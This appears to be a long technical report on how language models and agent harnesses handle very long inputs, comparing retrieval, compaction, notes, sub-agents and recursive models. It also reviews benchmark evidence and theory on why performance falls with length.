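Retrieval takes little computation and works well when the answer is in a few places and its wording is predictable. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested GPT-5 on research questions about collections of 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens per collection. The collections were too large for GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, but an agent that used GPT-5 with keyword search answered 51 percent of the questions correctly.

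In the audit, a search for database commands would quickly find most of the places where the application queries its database, but it would help much less in deciding which of them are unsafe. A missing check leaves no text to search for, and the function that does the checking may have an uninformative name such as "tidy".

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar weakness. One of its tasks has 700 memos, 15 of which contradict facts that other memos establish together. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another says that her class is on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third says that the Algebra teacher's class is on Friday afternoon. GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 memos in 44 percent of cases when it read all 700, but in only 6 percent when it used embedding search. The search returned memos on the same subject but often missed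 one needed to spot the contradiction.

### Splitting the text and merging the answers

A harness can instead have the model read everything in parts and merge the partial answers. Sandlund notes that as early as 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3, despite its small context window, to summarise sections of books and then summarise the summaries.

The company could split its code into 40 parts of 100,000 tokens. Reading them all once would cost $16 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens. With full attention, the part of the computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length would be a fortieth of that for a single 4-million-token prompt.

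If the order of the parts doesn't matter, separate calls to the model can read them at the same time, and the harness can merge the results in pairs until one is left. If the order does matter, each call has to read the next part, update a running record and pass it on, which is slower. A part can also end in the middle of something important, so Sandlund's agents read another 200 tokens at a time until the last item is complete.

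The partial answers must contain the information needed to merge them. One of Sandlund's training questions is how many sections of a text have more sentences with a proper noun than without. A model that reads half a section can't determine which kind is more common in the whole section, so it has to return both counts for a later step to add to those from the other half.

The method misses connections between parts. A part that contains a database query looks harmless if the code that lets in unchecked text is in another part. The company could load every pair of parts together, but 40 parts make 780 pairs, or 156 million tokens, which would cost about $624 to read. It would do better to have the model list the functions in each part that pass on user text and those that query the database, then match the lists with an ordinary program. That requires someone, or the model, to know in advance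 which facts will matter.

Shorter tasks seem to reduce errors. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026) describes a pipeline that reads web pages to find out which hospitals use which software. The model must support every claim with an unbroken quotation from the page, but it sometimes joins two pieces and drops the characters between them. It did so in 6 of 100 quotations when it reported one relation in a call, and in 15 of 100 when it reported four to seven. These figures compare calls by how much the model had to report, not by how much it had to read. Pages that support many claims may also have a more awkward layout, so the amount of output may not explain the whole difference.

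Duran and colleagues also measured the errors that can result from showing a model only part of a page. In their pipeline, five model calls vote on each claim after seeing at most 6,000 characters around the quotation. The vote rejected 594 claims that an earlier call had confirmed after reading the whole page, and 391 of those claims were correct. The missing evidence was often elsewhere on the page, for instance in a "Trusted by" heading above a row of logos.

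### Compaction

Agents gradually fill their context windows, mostly with opened files and tool output. Compaction replaces the older material with a summary so the agent can continue working. According to Sandlund, it is the default in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Anthropic's guidance for developers also describes a milder form, tool-result clearing. The harness deletes old results that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record of the call. In the audit, the text of a file would disappear from the context, but a line recording that the agent had read it would remain. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Agentic AI's online digest of Anthropic's advice, explains that with full compaction, Claude Code continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic advises developers who write their own compaction instructions to capture everything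 relevant first, then remove what proves superfluous.

The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), another digest of the same advice, recommends compaction for tasks with a lot of back-and-forth. Compaction suits a code audit less well. Early on, the agent might read that the function "tidy" removes spaces but not quotation marks, and leave this out of its summary because it seems trivial. If it finds a database query hundreds of files later that relies on "tidy" for protection, it will no longer have the detail it needs to judge whether the query is safe.

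Zhang and colleagues found that compaction raised GPT-5's score on the 1,000-document questions to 70.5 percent, well above keyword search but about 20 points below their own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because they used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money. Developers have also begun to train models to compact well, and Sandlund cites OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Composer, from the coding company Cursor, as examples.

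### Notes and memory files

An agent can save notes to a file outside the context window and reread them when it needs them. During the audit, it could record every function that passes on user text, with the file and line number, and consult the list whenever it reaches a database query. The notes survive compaction and the end of a session. The Daily Compress recommends such notes for development work with clear milestones.

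The agent has to decide what to write in its notes before it knows what it will need, and it has to find the right note later. Notes can also preserve mistakes. If the agent writes that "tidy" is a safe check, it may trust that line for the rest of the audit without rereading the function.

Pokémon games became a popular test of note-keeping in 2025 because a full game takes thousands of steps, far more than fit in any context window. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Pokémon Blue, spent hours looking for an item called Tea that exists only in later remakes of the game. Google reported that such false beliefs could get into the goals and summaries the model wrote for itself and could take a long time to correct.

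Gemini nevertheless finished the game, and its second run took about half as long after the developer revised the harness. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when it could save files, wrote itself a navigation guide as it played. Agentic AI says that Claude kept precise tallies over thousands of steps and used its notes to keep track of objectives, explored regions and combat strategies when its context was reset. Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, did better at Slay the Spire with a notes file, which also suggests that notes help, though whether better notes amount to learning is a separate question.

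### Sub-agents with their own windows

A lead agent can also plan the work, divide it among sub-agents that each start with an empty context window, and read their summaries. According to The Daily Compress, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. This suits complex research in which several lines of inquiry can proceed at once. Agentic AI's *Context Engineering* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent.

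For the audit, 40 sub-agents could each take 100,000 tokens of code. If each returned a 1,500-token summary, the lead agent would read only 60,000 tokens. But the Linux kernel, which Sandlund puts at about 300 million tokens, would need 3,000 such sub-agents. Their summaries would total 4.5 million tokens and overflow the lead agent's window, so the harness would need another layer of agents between the sub-agents and the lead.

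The summaries lose detail, as in compaction, and the sub-agents may make incompatible assumptions. One could treat "tidy" as a safe check while another reports every query that relies on it. Agentic AI notes that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, therefore advises that sub-agents avoid making decisions. Sub-agents can reduce the loss of detail by saving their full findings to files and sending the lead agent only a reference, which it can use to look up what the summary left out.

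### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues' method, the Recursive Language Model or RLM, combines several of these ideas and lets the model choose among them. It works as follows:

1. The harness stores the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only a short description of it, such as its length and its first few lines.
2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example to list the files or search for a word.
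3. The harness runs the code and shows the model only a short, truncated part of the output.
4. The code can call a language model on any piece of the text, including inside a loop, and store the answers in new variables.
5. The process repeats until the model gives an answer or names a variable that contains it.

In an ordinary agent, the prompt takes up room in the context window, and the model has to write each request to a sub-agent separately. In a recursive language model (RLM), the model can write three lines of code that send a thousand requests. The program can also assemble the answer from stored pieces, so the answer can be longer than anything the model could write in one go.

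For the audit, the model might write code that finds every function with a database query, prompts a sub-model about each one and records which other functions supply its input. Ordinary code could then trace these chains of functions from file to file. Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler real case, in which GPT-5 had to identify which of four statements about a codebase was true. The codebase was 900,000 tokens long, more than three times GPT-5's window. GPT-5 split the code into parts, had sub-models search them for clues, used another call to combine the clues and chose the right statement, at a total cost of $0.27.

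The table shows the main results as percentages, with the average cost per question in brackets where Zhang and colleagues report it. GPT-5 directed the work, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

| Task | Input, in tokens | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with compaction | OpenCode, input stored in a file | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, questions about codebases | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 64.0 | 62.0 ($0.11) |
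| BrowseComp-Plus, research questions | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 94.0 | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG, classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 52.0 | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, listing matching pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 4.8 | 58.0 ($0.33) |

GPT-5 alone did badly on the first two tasks, at least partly because many or all of the inputs did not fit in its context window. Keeping the text outside the window was enough to solve most of that problem. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, could read the input from a file, it did slightly better than the RLM.

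The inputs for the other two tasks fit easily in the context window. In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of general-knowledge questions and must say, for example, whether more of them have a place or a number as the answer, which requires classifying nearly every entry. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of users whose questions meet certain conditions. On these tasks, the RLM's advantage came from being able to call a model from inside a loop. Without sub-calls, it scored 36.0 on OOLONG, worse than GPT-5 reading the list directly, because it had to guess the categories from keywords.

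RLMs also did worse than a direct call in several other cases:

- **Short inputs.** The RLM beat GPT-5 consistently only on inputs of more than about 16,000 tokens.
- **Some reasoning problems.** On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent steps, an RLM raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent. But its score in mathematics fell from 26.0 to 5.6, and in computer science from 40.4 to 11.0. After Zhang and colleagues added advice on how to break up the problems, it beat the direct call in every subject.
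- **Deeper recursion with a weaker programmer.** Sub-models can themselves act as RLMs. With three levels of recursion, GPT-5 rose to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level but only 26.0 with two, below the 36.0 it got without a harness. It often made syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to do so.

The median RLM run cost less than a direct call to GPT-5, but the mean was higher because some runs went on much too long. On one simple task, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls, while GPT-5 made about ten. In another run, Qwen3-Coder built up an answer, started again five times to check it, and then returned a wrong answer instead of the one it had stored.

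*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), an independent test of RLMs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, was less favourable. Both models found a hidden fact every time when they read the text directly, but the RLM versions found it in 85 and 90 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 3.6 seconds when reading directly and 89 seconds as an RLM. With a second level of recursion it took nearly six minutes, and it once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the "magic numbers" it was asked to find in the text.

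Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6 to 60.0 percent when it ran as an RLM, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0 to 42.1 percent. DeepSeek's original score was 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found the answers. Wang used only 20 questions per test, ran each once and kept the OOLONG inputs below about 65,000 tokens. The results are a good reason not to use an RLM when a model can already handle the text, but they provide little evidence about texts that don't fit.

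*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursive models with a fixed number of levels can solve no more problems than a model that summarises its work within one window, but that they can solve far harder problems if the number of levels can grow with the problem. The proof only covers what is possible in principle, and Qwen3-Coder's results show how quickly errors can cancel the advantage of deeper recursion.

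### Training models to manage their own context

Models may do badly in these harnesses because they have had little training in using them. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working as an RLM. Its scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28 percent on the four tasks in the table, although the examples came from other kinds of task.

Sandlund's *Trained Agentic Context Management* reduces the harness to two tools. One reads a chosen range of the document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask. The model has to decide how to divide the work, and without training, most models divided it badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the entire document in one window or passed the original question unchanged to a sub-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 delegated so much that a test of 100 questions cost $300.

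Sandlund then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, on synthetic demonstrations of splitting and merging. He limited each agent to 8,000 tokens and compared the result with GPT-5.4, which read the whole document in a million-token window. These are the scores on OOLONG-synth, a broader version of the classifying and counting test:

| Document length, in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Trained model, 8,000 tokens per agent |
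|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. That is a little generous, since the small model was nine points behind at 160,000 tokens, but with only 30 questions at each length the real gap could easily be smaller or larger. The result is still impressive, because the small model was trained on documents no longer than about 14,000 tokens. The original Qwen model scored 38.8 on the same 40,000-token documents when it read everything directly.

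GPT-5.4 stayed ahead of the small model on RULER, a set of mostly easier retrieval tests, with 95.4 percent against 85.8 at 320,000 tokens. The small model found hidden facts perfectly at every length, but its score for naming the most common words in a text fell from 100 percent at 10,000 tokens to 18 percent at 320,000. The agents passed on only part of their word counts, so words that were common overall but rare in each part dropped out. In the same way, an audit could miss a minor weakness that occurs in all 40 parts of the code if every sub-agent left it out.

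### Comparing harnesses

*LongHarness Bench* compares four harnesses on the same tasks and counts only answers that are exactly right. Besides the contradictory memos, the model has to find the five people out of 160 who meet several conditions, trace an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records, and identify which of 200 programs do the same thing. The inputs are roughly 100,000 tokens or somewhat longer, so the models can also read them directly.

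The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results, in percent. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents that work with files and a command line. ReAct here uses embedding search.

| Harness | People | Memos | Calculation | Programs | Average | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct reading | 58 | 44 | 94 | 44 | 60.0 | $0.82 |
| mini-swe-agent | 42 | 100 | 88 | 42 | 68.0 | $0.82 |
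| RLM | 44 | 92 | 76 | 2 | 53.5 | $4.30 |
| ReAct | 32 | 6 | 82 | 52 | 43.0 | $1.93 |
| OpenCode | 56 | 10 | 96 | 0 | 40.5 | $2.90 |

Every harness improved results on at least one task and worsened them on others. The harnesses would have looked better on older tests, since all four beat direct reading when Pham and colleagues ran them on OOLONG-synth.

The memo task is most like the audit because both require combining facts from different places. With mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a short program to check every claim against them. It got every case right at $0.58 each. The RLM scored 92 percent but cost $7.23 because it sent so much of the text through sub-models. With OpenCode, the model often reread the memos or used overlapping checks, and it succeeded in only 10 percent of cases.

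On the program task, the RLM sensibly began by grouping the programs by purpose. But many programs in each group differed only in small details of behaviour, so it still had too many candidates for the final comparison and scored 2 percent.

These results suggest that the company should have its agent read each file once, record how data moves through every function and let a program follow the connections. They don't show that this would work at 4 million tokens, which is about 30 to 40 times the length of these inputs.

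### Does the credit belong to the model?

A harness gives a model ways to handle a long text, but the results depend heavily on how well the model uses them. With mini-swe-agent as the harness for all five models, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 68 percent, GLM-5.3 42.5, Qwen3.8-27B 33, Gemini 3.8 Flash 25 and Kimi K2.6 only 0.5.

A harness can still make up for a model's weakness. Pham and colleagues found that weaker models generally gained more from one, although Kimi K2.6 hardly gained at all. Qwen3.8-27B got nothing right when it read the texts directly but averaged 38.5 percent with OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 8 points from its best harness.

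On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.1 with lists of 32,000 tokens, far below its limit, so overflow can't explain the low score. As an RLM, with the weaker GPT-5-mini classifying the entries, it scored 58.0. The models could evidently judge individual entries and write the code to combine them, but GPT-5 could not do all of this reliably in a single pass. Few people could list thousands of pairs without pen and paper either, so it seems unfair to count the need for a tool as a failure of reasoning.

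A failure is more telling when the model has the tools but fails to use them well. The untrained models in Sandlund's harness sometimes delegated the entire task in its original wording, which a competent auditor would not do with an assistant. Harness designers often supply this judgement themselves. Duran and colleagues decided in advance what each call in their pipeline should do, and Zhang and colleagues put worked examples of splitting into the RLM's instructions, which greatly improved its results. The designers deserve some of the credit for those results.

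Sandlund's experiment shows that a model can learn part of this judgement through ordinary training, but he chose the strategies himself and had stronger models help generate the demonstrations. When he tried reinforcement learning, which could have let the model improve on those strategies, the model settled on simpler ones and did worse. He thinks the method needs more computation than he could afford. Larger developers are already trying it. Moonshot, for example, used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 when to call sub-agents.

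## Do models use everything that is in the window?

A million-token window can hold the novelist's whole manuscript, but that is little help if the model misses much of the text. This kind of failure is the hardest to reconcile with the engineering view, because a larger window cannot fix it. Amodei attributes it to models receiving longer texts than they were trained on, which fits some of the evidence well. However, some kinds of task get harder with length for nearly every model, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this.

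### From hidden sentences to effective length

Developers first tested long contexts by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model for it, which is known as a needle-in-a-haystack test. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question with 10 to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 could do worse than when it answered from memory with no documents.

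RULER (2024) added harder tasks, such as following a chain of variables and naming the most common words in a text. It also popularised the idea of effective length, the longest input on which a model performs a task about as well as on short ones. Most models tested had an effective length of no more than half the advertised one, according to a summary of the RULER results in *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026).

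These tests are now mostly too easy for newer models. In Sandlund's experiments, GPT-5.4 still did very well on RULER at 320,000 tokens, but by that length its score on the counting test OOLONG-synth had fallen by a third. A model's effective length therefore depends on the task. GPT-5.4's is at least 320,000 tokens for finding facts and much less for counting.

### Padding a short problem

A simple way to test the effect of length is to add irrelevant text to a problem that a model can solve. Du, Tian and colleagues did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming tasks, and sums of three numbers from a list of 50. The facts came first, then the filler, then the question. In a separate test, they asked two open models to recite the problem word for word to check whether they could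 still find it.

With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower. Across models and tasks, Du and colleagues report performance losses of 13.9 to 85 percent at lengths well within the advertised context windows.

In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The prompt then differed from the short one only in the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score still fell from 97 to 47 on the sums and from 57 to 7 on the programming tasks.

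The model could not attend to the masked tokens, so they could not have distracted it, and the problem is probably how it handles distance. Training data contains few examples in which the relevant text is 30,000 tokens back, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the problem to this imbalance. More training at those distances could correct this.

The larger commercial models did better. With up to 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini's mathematics score rose. Claude lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions. That drop is so far out of line with its other results that it may reflect refusals or a problem with the answer format. All five models are now old, and few users send prompts with that much blank space.

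Mistral 7B recovered much of the loss when it first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from the copy alone. Its mathematics score with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5 to 66.7. The same method raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER's question-answering tasks by up to 4 points.

### Evidence scattered through real documents

Users mostly send documents, not padding, and the answer may depend on several passages. Qin and colleagues built a benchmark called LURCH from 6,550 such questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, including company reports, scientific articles, novels and chat histories. For each question, they identified the passages that support the answer and measured how far apart they are:

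dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Here L is the length of the text, S is the amount of evidence in it, and H is the distance from the start of the first supporting passage to the end of the last. Suppose the 753,000-token manuscript contains five remarks about the forged will, totaling 1,000 tokens. The dispersion is 0.66 if the remarks are spread over 500,000 tokens, and about 0.01 if they all fall within 10,000 tokens.

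They then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on shorter and longer texts from the same source (the 25th and 75th percentiles of length). The models scored 1.13 points lower on the longer texts when the evidence was close together and 2.01 points lower when it was dispersed. According to the abstract, performance "degrades sharply" with dispersed evidence, but two points is a small loss.

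Two other properties of the question mattered about as much as length. In the same comparison, the average loss was 1.66 points for length, 2.14 for the share of the text that is evidence, and 1.60 for the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another.

LURCH may understate how much long inputs hurt performance. It contains no texts below 32,000 tokens, so it cannot detect losses that occur below that length. For sources that did not mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept only the questions that Gemini 3.7 Flash answered correctly from the evidence alone in all three attempts, which removed many hard ones. They also compared different questions at different lengths, so other differences between the questions could hide part of the effect or exaggerate it.

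Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found larger losses in a test of 35 open-weight models. A program generated the documents from a database, which made it easy to check every answer. The overall accuracy of GLM 4.5, one of the best models, fell from about 97 percent at 32,000 tokens to about 87 percent at 128,000.

Some of the questions were about things the documents never mention, so any specific answer had to be invented. The best model invented answers to 1.19 percent of these questions at 32,000 tokens. The lowest rate was nearly three times as high at 128,000 tokens, and every model exceeded 10 percent at 200,000. But Roig could test only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5 was not among them. A longer collection also presumably contains more documents, which by itself makes questions about totals harder.

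### When the length stays the same

A text can also become much harder without getting longer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens. The models had to find the one place where five strings in a row are in alphabetical order. These are the success rates in percent for the three strongest models, with high reasoning effort:

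| List | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| With eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With eight near misses grouped around the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |

A near miss is a run of five with two neighbours swapped. Grouping the near misses with the target probably makes that part of the list stand out, so the model can check it closely.

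The effect of the scattered near misses is hard to explain, though. About one in 60 runs of five random strings has this pattern by chance, so the plain list should already contain more than 400 of them, and eight more should make little difference. The effect was also much weaker when Jain and Velingker used words from real documents. In that test, Opus fell from 61 to 49 percent, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36.

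Another of their experiments is easier to interpret because the token count stayed at 128,000. They used shorter strings to fit in about 60,000 of them, which gave GPT-5.4 more than twice as many places to check, and its success rate fell from 92 to 10 percent.

Most failures in these tests occurred because the model reached its output limit, normally 16,000 tokens, before it finished searching. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the run in the plain list 92 percent of the time, up from 62 percent. The benchmark therefore measures partly how well a model reads and partly how much reasoning it is allowed to write.

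### Tracking changes and learning patterns

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, argue that most long-context tests measure only recall, meaning finding an answer that is stated somewhere in the text. They designed 12 tasks in which the model has to work out the answer from many parts of the input.

Six of the tasks require **state tracking**. In the simplest, the model reads a long list of swaps between cups and must say where the balls end up. In others, it must track orders in a simulated market, or give a few lines of a program as they stand after a long series of edits. Missing one relevant change can make the final answer wrong.

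The other six tasks require **pattern learning**. In one, the model sees many rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two players and has to estimate what each will play next. In another, it has to predict a strong chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. Longer inputs contain more examples, so a model that uses its input well should get better at these tasks as the text grows.

Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the commercial ones also at 512,000. They converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths, because the tasks use different scales. The table shows some of the averages. Its last row shows simple strategies that ignore most of the text, such as guessing that each pile of coins has not changed.

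| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Kimi Linear | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

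All five models got worse at state tracking, and at 128,000 tokens the two open models did about as well as guessing. None was better at pattern learning with 16 times as much text, though some improved at lengths in between. The commercial models recalled facts almost perfectly even at 512,000 tokens, but at that length they often did no better than guessing on the cup, coin and market tasks.

Some of the test conditions were unusually strict. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking, although a short program could follow the cups perfectly. In practice, an agent that needs to know what a file contains after 200 edits can open it. The researchers also limited the open models to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Some older models scored near zero at 128,000 tokens because the input and output together no longer fit in their windows. The commercial models answered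 only 50 questions per task, so a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The pattern-learning scores are also hard to judge because nobody knows the best score the inputs allow. Two of the tasks ask for the direction and size of market movements, with five answer choices. The average for all models was 23 percent, and guessing gives about 20, so those inputs may contain very little to learn.

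Even so, the models' written reasoning shows real mistakes. Given a long history of market data, GPT-OSS-120B found two examples in which the answer equalled the last number in the row, treated that as the rule and ignored the rest of the text.

### Attention dilution

The attention formula suggests one reason why long texts are harder. Softmax divides a fixed total of weight among all the tokens, so each extra token leaves a little less for the one that matters. Suppose the right token's score is 10 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. Its weight among n tokens is

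e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

A lead of 10 gives the token e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of each other token. That is 96 percent of the total weight among 1,000 tokens, 18 percent among 100,000 and 2 percent among a million. To keep 96 percent among a million, the token would need a lead of 16.9. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in *Softmax Is Not Enough* (2024) that no trained attention head can stay focused on the best match at every context length. A head's scores fall within a limited range, so the best match can outscore the other tokens by only a limited amount. In a long enough context, even the best match gets almost no weight.

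The proof doesn't specify how long the text has to be, and the limit is less severe than it sounds because the lead a head needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A head that can produce a lead of 30 would still give the right token 91 percent of the weight among a trillion tokens.

A common remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. The logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand, so a lead of 10 at 1,000 tokens becomes 20 at a million, which gives the right token 99.8 percent of the attention. YaRN sharpens the scores similarly, using a factor that depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the new window's length to the old one's. Veličković and colleagues instead adjust the factor according to how widely the attention is spread. Sparse attention also helps. If a model keeps only 2,048 tokens, a lead of 10 gives the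 right token 91 percent of the attention, provided that the indexer has selected it.

Sharper attention gives even more weight to the wrong token if that token has the highest score. It also makes it harder for a head to weight many tokens evenly, and even weighting may be useful for counting.

Dilution probably does not explain most of the measured losses. The leading models find exact facts among 512,000 tokens, so their attention heads must be able to score the relevant tokens far enough above the rest. Dilution also cannot explain why Llama still did worse when Du and colleagues masked the filler, because masked tokens get no attention weight.

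It may matter more when the match is vague. A remark that hints at the forged will without using the word might score only 3 points higher than 50 other passages about letters and inheritances. Even if the remark and those 50 passages received all the weight, the remark's share would be 29 percent.

### Why state tracking needs more than attention

In the cup game, the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 puts it under cup 3. In the opposite order, it ends up under cup 2. The obvious method is to go through the swaps one at a time. But a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel and can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers, so a model with 96 layers cannot make 8,000 successive updates in a single pass.

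The model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, which takes only 13 rounds for 8,000 swaps. Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that a transformer can represent shortcuts of this kind.

But the number of rounds still grows with the text, while the number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) places fixed-depth transformers in a limited class of computations. Most theorists believe that computations in this class cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, such as the five cups on each table in the LEAPS cup task, at every length.

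As with dilution, the theorem sets no practical limit at current context lengths, because 13 rounds would fit in 96 layers. The model still has to learn the shortcut, and training on ordinary text does little to encourage this.

Adding and removing coins is easier to track than swaps, because the order doesn't matter and attention can gather all the changes at once. This difference showed up in LEAPS, where Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coin task from 10 to 90 percent and scores on short inputs fell by as much as half. At 128,000 tokens, the models did worse than guessing on both versions.

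A model can get around the limit on depth by writing out its reasoning. After each swap, it can write down where the balls are and read this as input for the next step. The more text it writes, the more successive steps it can perform.

The difficulty is the number of tokens the reasoning can take. If a swap takes about 16 tokens to describe, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 8,000 swaps. They are spread over 100 tables, and the question concerns only one table, so about 80 swaps matter. A model could copy out those 80 and work through them in a few thousand tokens. One Qwen3.5 model instead began to list every swap for every table, and its reasoning broke off at swap 817.

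A higher token limit did not solve this. When Yen and colleagues tried limits of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, scores sometimes improved up to 16,000 but not beyond. They see the step-by-step listing as a sign that models are fundamentally limited in using their internal representations to track state. It also suggests poor planning, because a model that can recall facts from the text should be able to pick out the 80 relevant swaps before it starts.

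Linear attention updates a running state as it reads, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that common models of this type have much the same theoretical limit as transformers. In practice, Kimi Linear did no better than guessing on long inputs. It also scored about the same when Yen and colleagues listed the market orders in reverse, which suggests that it wasn't updating a record of the market as it read.

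### Do larger and newer models use long inputs better?

If scaling alone solved the problem, larger models' scores should drop less on long texts than those of smaller models in the same family. Besides their own tasks, Yen and colleagues ran three older kinds of test on many open models: simple recall, MRCR and GraphWalks. MRCR gives the model a long conversation with several nearly identical requests and asks it to reproduce the reply to one of them. GraphWalks describes a large network as a list of links and asks which points connect to a given one, sometimes several steps away. The scores are percentages.

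| Test and model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Gemma 4 12B | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 94.5 |
| Recall, Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| MRCR, Gemma 4 12B | 73.3 | 48.6 | 38.9 | 29.9 |
| MRCR, Gemma 4 31B | 91.1 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| MRCR, Kimi Linear | 94.3 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 81.5 |
| GraphWalks, Qwen3-30B (2025, reasoning version) | 74.7 | 43.9 | 32.4 | 26.1 |
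| GraphWalks, Qwen3.5-35B (2026) | 78.3 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 78.3 |

Size helped Gemma on MRCR. The larger model kept 69 percent of its short-text score at 128,000 tokens, while the smaller one kept 41 percent. But Kimi Linear, which uses far fewer parameters per token, did better than either. Size made little difference to state tracking, where both Gemma models scored slightly worse than guessing at 128,000 tokens.

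Meta advertised the same context window for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, but the larger model was worse at recalling facts from texts of 128,000 tokens. It scored 97.9 percent at 64,000 tokens but only 37.8 percent at 128,000, where the smaller model scored 72.5 percent.

Roig found that a model's family predicted how well it resisted inventing answers better than its size did. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, invented answers to about 15 percent of the trick questions. GLM 4.5 Air, which is less than a quarter of that size, invented answers to about 6 percent.

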